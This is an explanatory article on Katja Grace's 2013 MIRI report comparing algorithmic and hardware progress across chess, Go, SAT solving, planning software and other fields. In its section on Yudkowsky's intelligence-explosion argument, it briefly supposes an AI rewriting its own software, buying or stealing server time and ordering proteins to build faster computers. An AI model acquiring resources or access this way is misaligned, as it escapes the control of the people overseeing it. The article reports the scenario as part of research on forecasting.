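# Katja Grace's 2013 report "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains": origins, methods and main finding

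## Why MIRI wanted data on algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) is a technical report by Katja Grace on how fast computer algorithms have improved. Grace wrote it as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making very capable AI safe. She looked at programs that solve logic problems, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, planning problems from operations research, and machine learning. Her main finding is that better algorithms brought gains roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware.

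An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for doing a task. For example, a person looking for a name in a printed phone book of 1,000 pages could start at page one and keep turning, which would take about 500 pages on average. A faster method is to open the book in the middle, see which half must contain the name, open that half in the middle and so on, which takes about ten looks. Switching to this method is algorithmic progress, because the same reader checks only about a fiftieth as many pages. Finding a reader who works twice as fast is hardware progress, and it halves the time with either method. In computing, hardware progress means more computation per unit of time or money, which has historically doubled about every 18 months to two years. Algorithmic progress, also called software progress, means better performance from a fixed amount of hardware.

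### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's question

MIRI's interest in algorithmic progress goes back to a 1965 idea of I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

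Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, had debated this prospect with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which they later published as a book. On 29 April 2013 MIRI released a long follow-up by Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked quantitative questions about self-improving machines and left aside arguments that they are impossible in principle. Good's argument implies that intelligence would increase, but not by how much. If a machine is 10 percent smarter than its designers, its successor is 5 percent smarter than it, the next is 2.5 percent smarter again, and the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above that of the original designers. If every generation is instead 10 percent smarter than the last, there is no such ceiling.

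Yudkowsky calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system's thinking ability improves when it uses its present ability to improve itself. In a shorter announcement, *New report*, he asked whether this process would "die out or blow up". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, distinguished this question in *MIRI May Newsletter* from the more familiar one of when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky was asking how quickly such an AI would improve once it existed.

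### The reactor analogy

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with a pile of uranium. A neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round, so the number of neutrons is multiplied by k^n over n rounds. With k at 0.9, a hundred neutrons fall to about 35 in ten rounds. With k at 1.1, they grow to about 260, and with k at 2.3, roughly the value in a nuclear explosion, to more than 400,000.

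Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction, ran at a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006 on 2 December 1942, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, those released immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946. A pile with a prompt k of 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood the atoms. Someone who had only extrapolated from the graph could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky added that uranium is not intelligent and that he meant the pile as a simple illustration, not as evidence about AI.

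He attached a scenario to each range of k.

If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Most interesting problems require searching through exponentially many possibilities, so equal steps in performance require ever larger multiples of computing power. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log(w), and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so reinvestment stops producing gains almost at once. In this world engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, millions of copies achieve little more than one, and humans remain cheaper. Chipmakers lose their reason to build new factories, and life continues much as before, possibly for centuries.

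A k slightly above one gives "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as capable people reinvested the gains from earlier inventions, and moving the work from brains to chips would not obviously change the pattern. Any single AI would also be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people. On this view, growth would speed up gradually as AIs took over more of the work, giving people at least some time to react. Yudkowsky tentatively credited the view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

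The intelligence explosion proper needs a prompt k far above one. Yudkowsky's argument for it starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have required exponentially more selection. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains. An AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on more servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. It might then be clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by post and use them to build much faster computers. Yudkowsky expected an explosion of this kind, though he called his one-line version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified" and spent much of the paper on a longer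 version.

### Why scattered facts were not enough

Supporters of every scenario could find historical evidence for their view. Yudkowsky listed about a dozen facts that support different conclusions. Each time a fixed chess program's computing power is multiplied by the same factor, its rating rises by only a constant number of points, which suggests that progress would fizzle out. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but its chips improved even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

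He illustrated progress in software by comparing two chess systems. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had an Elo rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program on an ordinary desktop processor, had a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 500 points higher should take about 95 percent of the available points in their games.

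Some of this apparently large gain is surely algorithmic progress, but the comparison overstates it because Deep Blue also used hundreds of purpose-built chess chips, which a count of floating-point operations leaves out. Comparing two programs also doesn't show whether progress was steady or came in a single leap, or how much human work went into either one.

Yudkowsky cared most about the missing human work. He wanted causal models, for instance one that predicted chess strength from computing power and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms. A graph of strength over time shows neither. He made the same point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Suppose human researchers double computer speeds every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after it 4.5, and the sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 +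 … comes to 36 months, at which point speed would be infinite. He did not believe that number, because physical limits would prevent it, but he did believe that yearly progress should speed up when the researchers producing it get faster.

He proposed writing down each position as a set of growth curves and throwing out the ones that contradict the historical record. This only works if someone has quantified that record.

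He thought such a project could answer some questions better than others. Everyone at MIRI would have liked to know how long remained before an intelligence explosion, but he saw no way to get strong evidence on that. He had more hope of learning how steep self-improvement would be near human level, and whether its early stages would be smooth or "jerky". If growth were smooth, people could worry less about promising systems that were still improving slowly. He also wanted to know whether an AI less intelligent than a human could start the process because it could modify itself more easily, although he did not know where the evidence would come from. He already had opinions on other questions, such as whether human intelligence is close to a ceiling and whether an explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. On those, he wanted a more formal argument that outsiders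 could check.

MIRI would fund further work only if the prospect of real new answers was high relative to the cost. Yudkowsky estimated that the full project would be at least as large as a PhD thesis. He asked for people who knew mathematical economics, had experience fitting statistical models, and habitually guarded against their own biases, including a bias towards neutral conclusions. MIRI set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers.

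### Commission and release

Grace's survey was a much smaller undertaking than that, and MIRI did commission it. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) that Yudkowsky's paper "enabled" the report but that MIRI still "had to commission" it. He gave no date, fee or terms. He said the aims were to learn things that could inform MIRI's strategy and to do small bits of initial work that would make it easier for other researchers to contribute.

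Grace had already worked on Yudkowsky's paper, in which he thanked her for research assistance. Her report cites a reply, dated 22 April 2013, to a computer chess forum post titled "Questions for a Research Project", so she had probably started gathering data before his paper came out. Hanson saw a draft of the report on the private mailing list and quoted from it in early June in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias. MIRI announced the finished report on its blog on 2 August 2013, in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, and said the purpose was to shed light on "the question of intelligence explosion microeconomics". Grace last revised the report on 9 December 2013.

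### What Grace asked of the data

Grace opens by suggesting that if the smartest minds of the future are software, their intelligence may improve as fast as people or machines can improve the underlying algorithms. She therefore looks to the history of existing algorithms, listing the features that interest her and connecting each to an intelligence explosion.

| Question about past progress | What an answer would bear on |
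|---|---|
| How fast do algorithms improve? | How long an explosion might take |
| Does progress accelerate, or do returns diminish? | Whether a feedback loop could sustain itself, and whether leaders would stay ahead |
| Is progress smooth or lumpy, and how much comes from large insights rather than later tinkering? | How abrupt the change would be, and whether a small group could pull far ahead |
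| How predictable is progress? | How much an explosion would surprise people |
| How quickly do insights turn into better performance? | How much a lucky discovery would help whoever made it |
| How much does sharing between groups matter? | Whether one project could take off alone |
| Does a larger research team bring proportionally more progress? | How strongly AI could speed up AI research |

Grace suggests that if the record showed algorithms reliably doubling in quality over some period between six months and five years, an intelligence explosion might last about that long. This inference is loose, because one doubling is not obviously an explosion, and doubling performance at factoring numbers need not correspond to doubling performance at research.

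Grace warns against relying on raw rates of improvement. Machines smarter than humans would probably be more productive researchers, advanced AI would attract more investment because it would be worth more, and the population would be larger and have better technology. All of these would push progress above the historical rate. Her concern and her remedy resemble Yudkowsky's on Moore's law. She proposes finding out how much progress a given amount of effort produces, then asking what happens when the effort changes.

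Most of Grace's data concern results rather than effort, which is harder to measure. Even when a chess program belongs to one person, outsiders rarely know how many hours that person spent on it or how many ideas came from other programmers. She describes the report as "a collection of first glances".

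## How the report separated software gains from hardware gains

Most of the records Grace found mix gains from software with gains from hardware. Her evidence falls into four kinds, depending on how she could tell the two apart.

- Fixed-hardware tests run old and new programs on the same machine, so any difference comes from software. Competitions for SAT solvers (programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula) work roughly this way. So do a test of successive versions of CPLEX, a program for planning problems, and a chess rating list called CCRL.
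- The subtraction method starts from total progress and takes away the part that faster hardware should have produced. Grace used it for chess and Go over several decades.
- For physics simulations, she relied on a split between hardware and software that other researchers had already made.
- For factoring and most of machine learning, she had no way to separate the two.

Tests on fixed hardware are the most direct evidence, but the hardware sometimes changed. The SAT organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, then switched in 2011 to newer ones with sixteen times as much memory. For CPLEX, Grace inferred from details in slides from a 2010 lecture that all the versions had run on the same hardware.

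For SAT solvers, Grace used the organisers' published records of how long each solver took on each problem, which gave her 190,074 data points from three competitions. For machine learning, she used published evaluations, conference slides, and emails in which two experts described their impressions of the field. For chess, she used old copies of rating lists from the Internet Archive. On one of these lists, CEGT, all the top chess programs lost around 200 points at the same time in 2012. Existing programs don't get worse, so Grace took this as a sign that the list's methods had changed.

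### Counting in doublings

Suppose that over ten years computers become 64 times faster, and a new program needs only an eighth as much computation as the old one. The task then runs 512 times faster, which is nine doublings. Hardware supplied six of them and software three, so measured in doublings the software gain is half as large as the hardware gain. Comparing 8 with 64 directly would make it look only an eighth as large.

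Doublings are the better unit because they add up, so we can subtract hardware's part from the whole. They also give the same ratio for any length of time. If both trends continue for another ten years, the factors become 4,096 and 64, and the raw ratio falls from an eighth to a sixty-fourth, while the ratio in doublings stays at a half. Grace doesn't name a unit for her figure of 50 to 100 percent, but it makes most sense as a ratio of doublings.

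The choice of unit also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Grace notes that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on another. If a chess program's speed doubles every year, the number of positions it examines grows by more each year, while its Elo rating rises by a roughly constant amount. Gains in machine translation accuracy were slowing in percentage terms, but she argues that a point gained above 90% adds more to the software's usefulness than a point gained between 30% and 40%. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, she suggests measuring the output in the same unit as the input. The simplest case would be an AI that uses computing power to find ways to save computing power.

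### Chess: fifty points a year

The top programs on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list gained about 50 Elo points a year between 1985 and 2007. An older estimate, starting in 1960, is about 40 a year. Grace's summary figure is around 50 a year over four decades. To find software's share of this gain, she needed to know how many points a doubling of hardware adds, and she had three estimates.

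The oldest estimate comes from BELLE, a chess machine built by Ken Thompson. He made copies of BELLE play each other, with one copy searching one level deeper (one more move by one player). Grace reports a gain of about 200 rating points per level for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Searching one more level required about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points.

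Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, lists average gains of 246 and 217 points per level for two published BELLE experiments, which would make a doubling worth 95 or 84 points. But each match lasted only 20 games. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, a side that scores 75 percent over 20 games could be anywhere from about 40 to 480 points stronger. Averaging several matches helps, but Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments of this type measured the differences reliably. He then ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6 and showed with 95 percent confidence that each extra level helps less than the one before. A single figure for the value of a doubling over four decades is therefore a simplification.

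The relationship between search levels and speed has also changed. In a forum thread, *Computer Chess Strength*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt estimated that an extra level adds more like 50 rating points in newer programs. Searching that extra level also often takes less than twice the time, because these programs search more selectively.

Grace's second estimate comes from what she calls "forum folklore" among chess programmers, according to which doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40.

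The third comes from 2008, when SSDF moved its tests to a new computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. From comparisons on the CCRL list, Grace estimated that the 64-bit system added about 30 points and each doubling of cores added 30 to 60, so the two doublings added 60 to 120. That leaves between -30 and 30 points for processor speed, which she gives as 0 to 30. She describes these numbers as close to the folklore, but by the folklore, the gain should have been 140 points even before counting the 64-bit system, with 60 for the doubled speed and 40 for each doubling of cores.

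If each doubling of hardware speed adds 60 points and hardware speed doubles every two years, faster machines account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year, which leaves 20 for software. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates and for a doubling time of 18 months.

| Elo points per hardware doubling | Left for software each year if hardware doubles every two years | Left for software each year if hardware doubles every 18 months |
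|---|---|---|
| 30 (top of the range from the SSDF change) | 35 | 30 |
| 60 (forum folklore) | 20 | 10 |
| 77 (BELLE) | 11 | none |

Grace says that the estimates are "very noisy" but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of all progress. They are also consistent with software being responsible for anywhere from none to 70 percent of progress, or more if a doubling is really worth less than 30 points. For hardware and software to contribute equally, a doubling must be worth 50 points if hardware doubles every two years, or 37.5 points if it doubles every 18 months. Her estimates fall on both sides of these values.

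Grace had good reason to think that software contributed something. On equivalent hardware, the CCRL list rates the chess program Rybka 4.1 about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program in 2006. Software clearly improved in those years, and it would be surprising if it had not improved earlier too. But almost all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump, so she could not assume the same rate for the earlier decades, when progress was steadier.

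A later statistical study attributed far more of the improvement to hardware. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected 31 data points on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, while the programs' computing power grew by 38 percent a year, doubling about every two years. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including better algorithms.

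That 12 percent is a poor measure of software's contribution. Hardware and software both improved over these decades, and computing power is the only explanatory variable in the regression. Any software progress that kept pace with hardware therefore counts as an effect of hardware. The 73 points per doubling is probably too high for the same reason.

### When new hardware and a new program arrive together

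The 2008 change at SSDF also shows how easily the subtraction method can go wrong. Between 2007 and 2012, all the progress at the top of the SSDF list came in one jump around the end of 2008. SSDF brought in its new computer at the same time that Deep Rybka 3 took over first place from Rybka 2.3.1. Someone with only the SSDF list could have credited the whole jump to either the new hardware or the new software.

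Grace separated the software gain from the hardware gain by looking at two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, which did not change their hardware at the time. Both show a large jump when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, so the new program was much stronger. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points bigger than the other two, which is what the average program on the SSDF list gained from the new computer. Grace concluded that the new program and the new computer had each produced a large jump. Her copies of the other two lists go back only to 2006, so she could not check earlier jumps this way.

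### Go: one stone a year

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap between two players. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the evidence comes from the Ing Cup, which ran until 2000 and offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young human players with smaller and smaller handicaps. Progress there was uneven and averaged slightly less than a stone a year. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it didn't change for three years. Later evidence comes from KGS, an online Go server, where a program called Zen19 improved by close to one rank a year from 2009.

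Grace estimated the effect of hardware from experiments with three programs that choose moves by simulating many games to the end. The experimenters varied how many simulations a program could run per move, which is a good stand-in for computing power. A doubling added around 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65 percent of games against a copy with half the computing power. Each further doubling added less than the one before.

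She concluded that hardware accounts for around half of progress in Go as well. Readers can't check this from her report, because it gives total progress in stones and the effect of hardware in Elo points, with no conversion between them. If hardware doubles every two years, it adds about 50 Elo points a year, which would be half of the progress only if a stone were worth about 100 points.

Thompson and colleagues converted Go ranks to Elo using the European Go Federation's scale and found an average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s. Subtracting 50 for hardware leaves 34, which would make software's share about 40 percent. This is a rough check at best, because their average includes AlphaGo and its successors, which came after Grace's report, and ratings from programs playing each other may not match a scale made for humans.

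A bigger problem is that subtracting a standard rate of hardware progress only works if developers keep using similarly expensive machines. Grace noted that programs on KGS could run on any hardware and tended to get more impressive machines for important competitions. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had doubled about every year since 1990. At a constant 100 points per doubling, that growth would account for more than the entire improvement, which can't be right because a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, made the programs significantly stronger in 2006. Most likely, the later doublings were worth much less than 100 points. In Thompson and colleagues' regression, computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation in Go ratings, against 88 percent in chess.

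### Rerunning old chess programs

Grace recommended that researchers run old programs on modern hardware to measure software's contribution directly. Hyatt, whom she thanks in her acknowledgements, had already done something like this in 2010 with his own chess program, Crafty. VandeWettering (2014) summarised the results in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software*. On the same machine, the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hardware had become about a thousand times faster, or ten doublings, and Hyatt's tests suggested that each doubling added about 80 points to Crafty's strength. Hardware therefore contributed about 800 points, and software contributed about a third of the total gain. Hyatt doubted that the 1995 program was more than 1,100 points weaker, but he expected the ratio of software to hardware gains to hold.

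Reruns become harder as the gap between programs grows. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first matched Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. That result shows that Rebel is much weaker but not by how much, because an Elo estimate requires the weaker program to win or draw some games. Other old programs, such as the 1997 version of Fritz, don't work with the software that testers now use to run matches.

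Hippke compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version. The older one needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software supplied a little over 60 percent of the progress. This comparison does not require guessing how many Elo points a doubling of computing power adds. Hippke also measured that, and found that the eightfold speedup gave the old version 189 points, or 63 per doubling, which is very close to the folklore figure. All the games were fast, with 30 seconds or less of thinking time, so the result may not hold for slower play.

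A Stockfish developer's estimate credits software with an even larger share of the gains. Uski (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, quotes the developer as saying that software gains since 2010 or 2011 were worth a factor of about 400 (8.6 doublings) and hardware gains a factor of 10 (3.3 doublings). The post gives no details of any test matches, so it deserves less weight than Hippke's experiment.

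Tom Adamczewski's broader study, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022), compared chess programs at a fixed clock speed and got a result closer to Hyatt's. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), he found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in explaining historical chess progress. This is a software-to-hardware ratio of about 50 percent, the bottom of Grace's range.

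The results differ partly because they cover different years. Hyatt's thousandfold speedup over 15 years means speed doubled every 18 months, but doubling took about 2.7 years for Hippke's processors and more than three for the Stockfish developer's. When hardware improves more slowly, software's share of the gains rises even if software improves no faster than before. Software also seems to have improved faster, since Crafty gained 24 points a year on fixed hardware and Stockfish gained about 47 a year on the CCRL list. But Hippke chose one of the best programs of its decade, and other programs may not have improved as quickly.

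## What each area showed and where the 50 to 100 percent figure comes from

Grace's figure of 50 to 100 percent is the size of software gains relative to hardware gains. Software therefore supplied between a third and a half of total progress.

For chess and Go, Grace thought software and hardware had contributed about equally, a ratio of around 100 percent. For SAT solvers and planning problems she gave only rates of improvement, but we can convert these to ratios. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years gains 0.5 doublings a year, and hardware that doubles every 18 months gains 0.67. Dividing an area's yearly software doublings by each of these numbers gives a range for its ratio.

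### SAT solvers

By Grace's own standard, the SAT competitions are the best evidence in the report. She trusted competitions more than retrospective studies, whose authors may pick examples that show fast progress. The 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions used 3,015 different problems, some from industry, some designed by hand and the rest generated randomly by computer.

Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver had solved. For each problem, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one. The ratio averaged 0.65, so the best time fell by an average of 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent per year.

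The random problems were new in each competition, but 25 types appeared in more than one. About half of the random problems have a solution, and those take very different amounts of time from the ones that don't. The median time for each type therefore varies depending on which kind of problem falls in the middle, so Grace compared the 25th and 75th percentiles instead.

| Problems | Time saved per year | Software doublings per year | Software-to-hardware ratio |
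|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted, 2007–2009 | 13% | 0.21 | 31–42% |
| Industrial and handcrafted, 2009–2011 | 36% | 0.64 | 96–129% |
| Industrial and handcrafted, both periods | 19% | 0.31 | 47–62% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 12% | 0.18 | 27–36% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 29% | 0.49 | 73–97% |

Only the 2007–2009 comparison used identical processors, and its ratio is below Grace's range. Grace doubted that the newer machines used in 2011 could explain why progress was almost three times as fast in the second period.

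Grace's averaging method probably makes SAT progress look slower than it was. Solving times are noisy, and if a solver happened to finish a problem unusually quickly in the first year, that problem will seem to have become harder. Averaging the ratios also shows less progress than taking their geometric mean, which is common in studies of planning software. If one problem becomes ten times faster to solve and another doesn't change, the average ratio of new to old solving time is 0.55, less than one doubling in speed, while the geometric mean is 0.32, or 1.7 doublings.

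The results may also be biased in the other direction, because the organisers publish their problems and developers can tune their solvers to any that are reused. Grace thought this effect was small because solvers had improved more on random problems, which nobody can see in advance. The improvement on random problems was greater at the 75th percentile but not at the 25th.

Performance usually improved more on harder problems. Industrial and handcrafted problems that initially took less than a second became 9 percent faster to solve each year, while those that initially took more than 100 seconds became 24 percent faster. Grace noted that if this pattern is general, progress on any single problem should slow as it gets easier. The random problems showed the same pattern at the 25th percentile but not at the 75th.

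The report's summary doesn't match these tables. It gives SAT progress as 5 to 15 percent a year, and Grace writes "in the realm of ten percent" in the conclusion. A 10 percent yearly reduction would give a ratio of only 23 to 30 percent. MIRI's August 2013 announcement already had the 5 to 15 percent figure, so the figure predates the December revision. It may come from earlier calculations, but Grace doesn't explain it.

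Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) later compared the effects of better software and better hardware directly in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved, by solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
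| New solvers | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, which puts the ratio near 100 percent, well above most of the competition figures.

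The experiment also shows that the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. MapleSat19 won a major SAT contest in 2019, but on the 1999 computer it solved fewer problems than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers had tuned it for modern machines. The research team also had to choose problems the old computer could handle, and they warn that other problem sets might give different results.

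### Planning problems and the 43-million-fold speedup

Mixed integer programming (MIP) finds the best solution to a planning problem where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send to each warehouse. Grace's main evidence was a test of CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems. Speed roughly doubled every year, which is 150 to 200 percent of the rate of hardware progress.

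The test came from Robert Bixby. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, pointed out that he ran Gurobi, which sells MIP solvers, and so had an incentive to show large gains. They also knew of no related area with faster measured progress over the same period.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) puts the total speedup at 29,530. But Andrea Lodi compared the same first and last versions directly and found a geometric mean speedup of only 67.9 on 1,734 problems, according to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). That is 0.38 doublings a year, a ratio of 57 to 76 percent.

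The gap probably comes from problems that the old version couldn't finish. Each run stopped after 30,000 seconds, by which time the 1991 version had solved only 15 percent of the problems, against 67 percent for the 2007 version. If a problem would have taken the old version a year, recording 30,000 seconds leaves out most of the later improvement. Bixby's total appears to multiply the gains from one version to the next, which makes the time limit matter less. The ratio for MIP could therefore be within Grace's range or nearly twice its upper end, depending on how we treat unfinished problems.

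The ratio of software to hardware progress also depends on which hardware figure is used. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speedup for MIP between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold hardware speedup between 1993 and 2015. The two speedups amount to almost the same number of doublings, so the ratio is about 100 percent. The software speedup is close to the pace in Bixby's test, but the hardware estimate implies a doubling about every 14 months.

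Grace found less consistent progress in other kinds of optimisation. For one type of linear programming, where the quantities don't have to be whole numbers, algorithms had brought a 3,300-fold speedup by 2004 and hardware a 1,600-fold speedup. Algorithms then improved little until 2011. The data for a collection of staff-scheduling problems had too many gaps to show a clear trend.

The most famous number in this area is a 43-million-fold speedup. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 claim by a council of scientists that advises the US president that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. The council's evidence included a production-planning problem from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, which would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms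 for 43,000. A reply to the online question *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* adds back the council's qualification that this was "just one example".

The 82-year figure was almost certainly calculated rather than measured. Bixby's slides describe what appears to be the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On the same computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Software improvements therefore made solving it about 43,500 times faster. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for slower processors in 1988, gives just under 82 years.

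Comparing the 43,000-fold gain from software with the 1,000-fold gain from hardware makes software look 43 times as important. In doublings, software gained 15.4 and hardware 10, a ratio of about 154 percent. This is close to the CPLEX result, but it comes from one problem, which Grace thought was very likely chosen because it showed a large speedup.

Koch and colleagues later tested a wider range of solvers. They compared the best result from several programs of around 2001 with the best from programs of around 2020, all on the same modern computer. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for MIP, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. The ratios are 73 percent for linear programming and 131 percent for MIP.

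These ratios are high partly because hardware improved slowly. A 20-fold gain in about two decades is only 0.22 doublings a year, less than half the historical rate of 0.5 to 0.67. At the historical rate, the MIP ratio would be 42 to 56 percent.

The 50-fold figure also covers only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within 24 hours. In one benchmark set of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149 that the new ones could solve, typically in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues left these out of the average because including them would make the result depend on arbitrary choices. By changing the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved problem, they could produce any speedup from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold. They considered the newly solvable problems the largest part of the progress.

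### Physics simulations and factoring

Grace's physics data come from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy. In its graph of magnetic fusion simulations, software and hardware contributed about equally, a ratio of around 100 percent. According to the same report, algorithms played a much larger part in simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped these up by three orders of magnitude and better algorithms by another seven, a ratio of 233 percent.

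The graph came with little explanation, and Grace thought its authors were seeking support for simulation projects and had probably chosen examples that showed progress. The physics results are therefore better evidence of how fast algorithms can improve than of how fast they usually do.

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a larger number. The factoring record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. But record-setters had no time limit, and the computation they used grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990.

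A ten-thousand-fold increase over two decades is 0.66 doublings a year, about what hardware progress alone would provide. The records therefore show roughly what people could factor in a fixed amount of calendar time as both computers and algorithms improved. To separate out the contribution of better algorithms, Grace would have needed to know how much extra computation each additional digit requires when the algorithm stays the same. She found no good estimate of this, so she could not calculate a ratio for factoring.

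### Machine learning

Machine learning gives no ratio either, because most of Grace's data are accuracy scores and she had no record of how much computation each system used. The scores mostly showed rapid early gains followed by slow ones. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, for example, went from 60–77 percent accuracy in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but only 93.2 percent by 2008. Progress also slowed when measured by error rate, which fell by more than half in the first three years and by about a third in the next sixteen, although the tests weren't strictly comparable.

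The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a similar pattern in an email that Grace quotes. A trivial method often does fairly well. For instance, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. Moderately hard work then brings a clear improvement, but after that even large efforts add little.

Training data also complicated the comparison. In two studies of speech transcription, each time the training data grew by a given factor, the error rate fell by the same number of percentage points. A system can therefore improve through more data alone, without a change in its algorithm.

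Grace included one sign that the slowdown might not last. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs. The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun wrote in a 2013 email that the team had reached 15 percent error "when everyone else gets 25%". He credited an old method, a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks, so the improvement came from hardware and data as well as software.

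This part of the report is now almost completely out of date, because deep learning has carried transcription, translation and object recognition far past the levels where they had seemed to stall. Researchers have also found ways to measure the software gains. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed at the level of AlexNet, the Hinton team's program, and found that the computation needed to train a system to that level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, which puts the ratio of software to hardware progress at roughly 110 to 150 percent.

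### Does the headline figure fit?

In her conclusion, Grace cites the results for SAT, MIP, chess and Go as evidence that algorithms and hardware contributed roughly equally, but her SAT and MIP figures don't support this. Her estimate of 10 percent a year for SAT is about a quarter of hardware's rate, and her yearly doubling for MIP is one and a half to two times that rate. Algorithmic progress in chess, Go and the fusion simulations was near 100 percent of hardware progress, but the chess and Go estimates are very uncertain. The SAT tables, which are better evidence than her 10 percent estimate, mostly give ratios between 30 and 100 percent.

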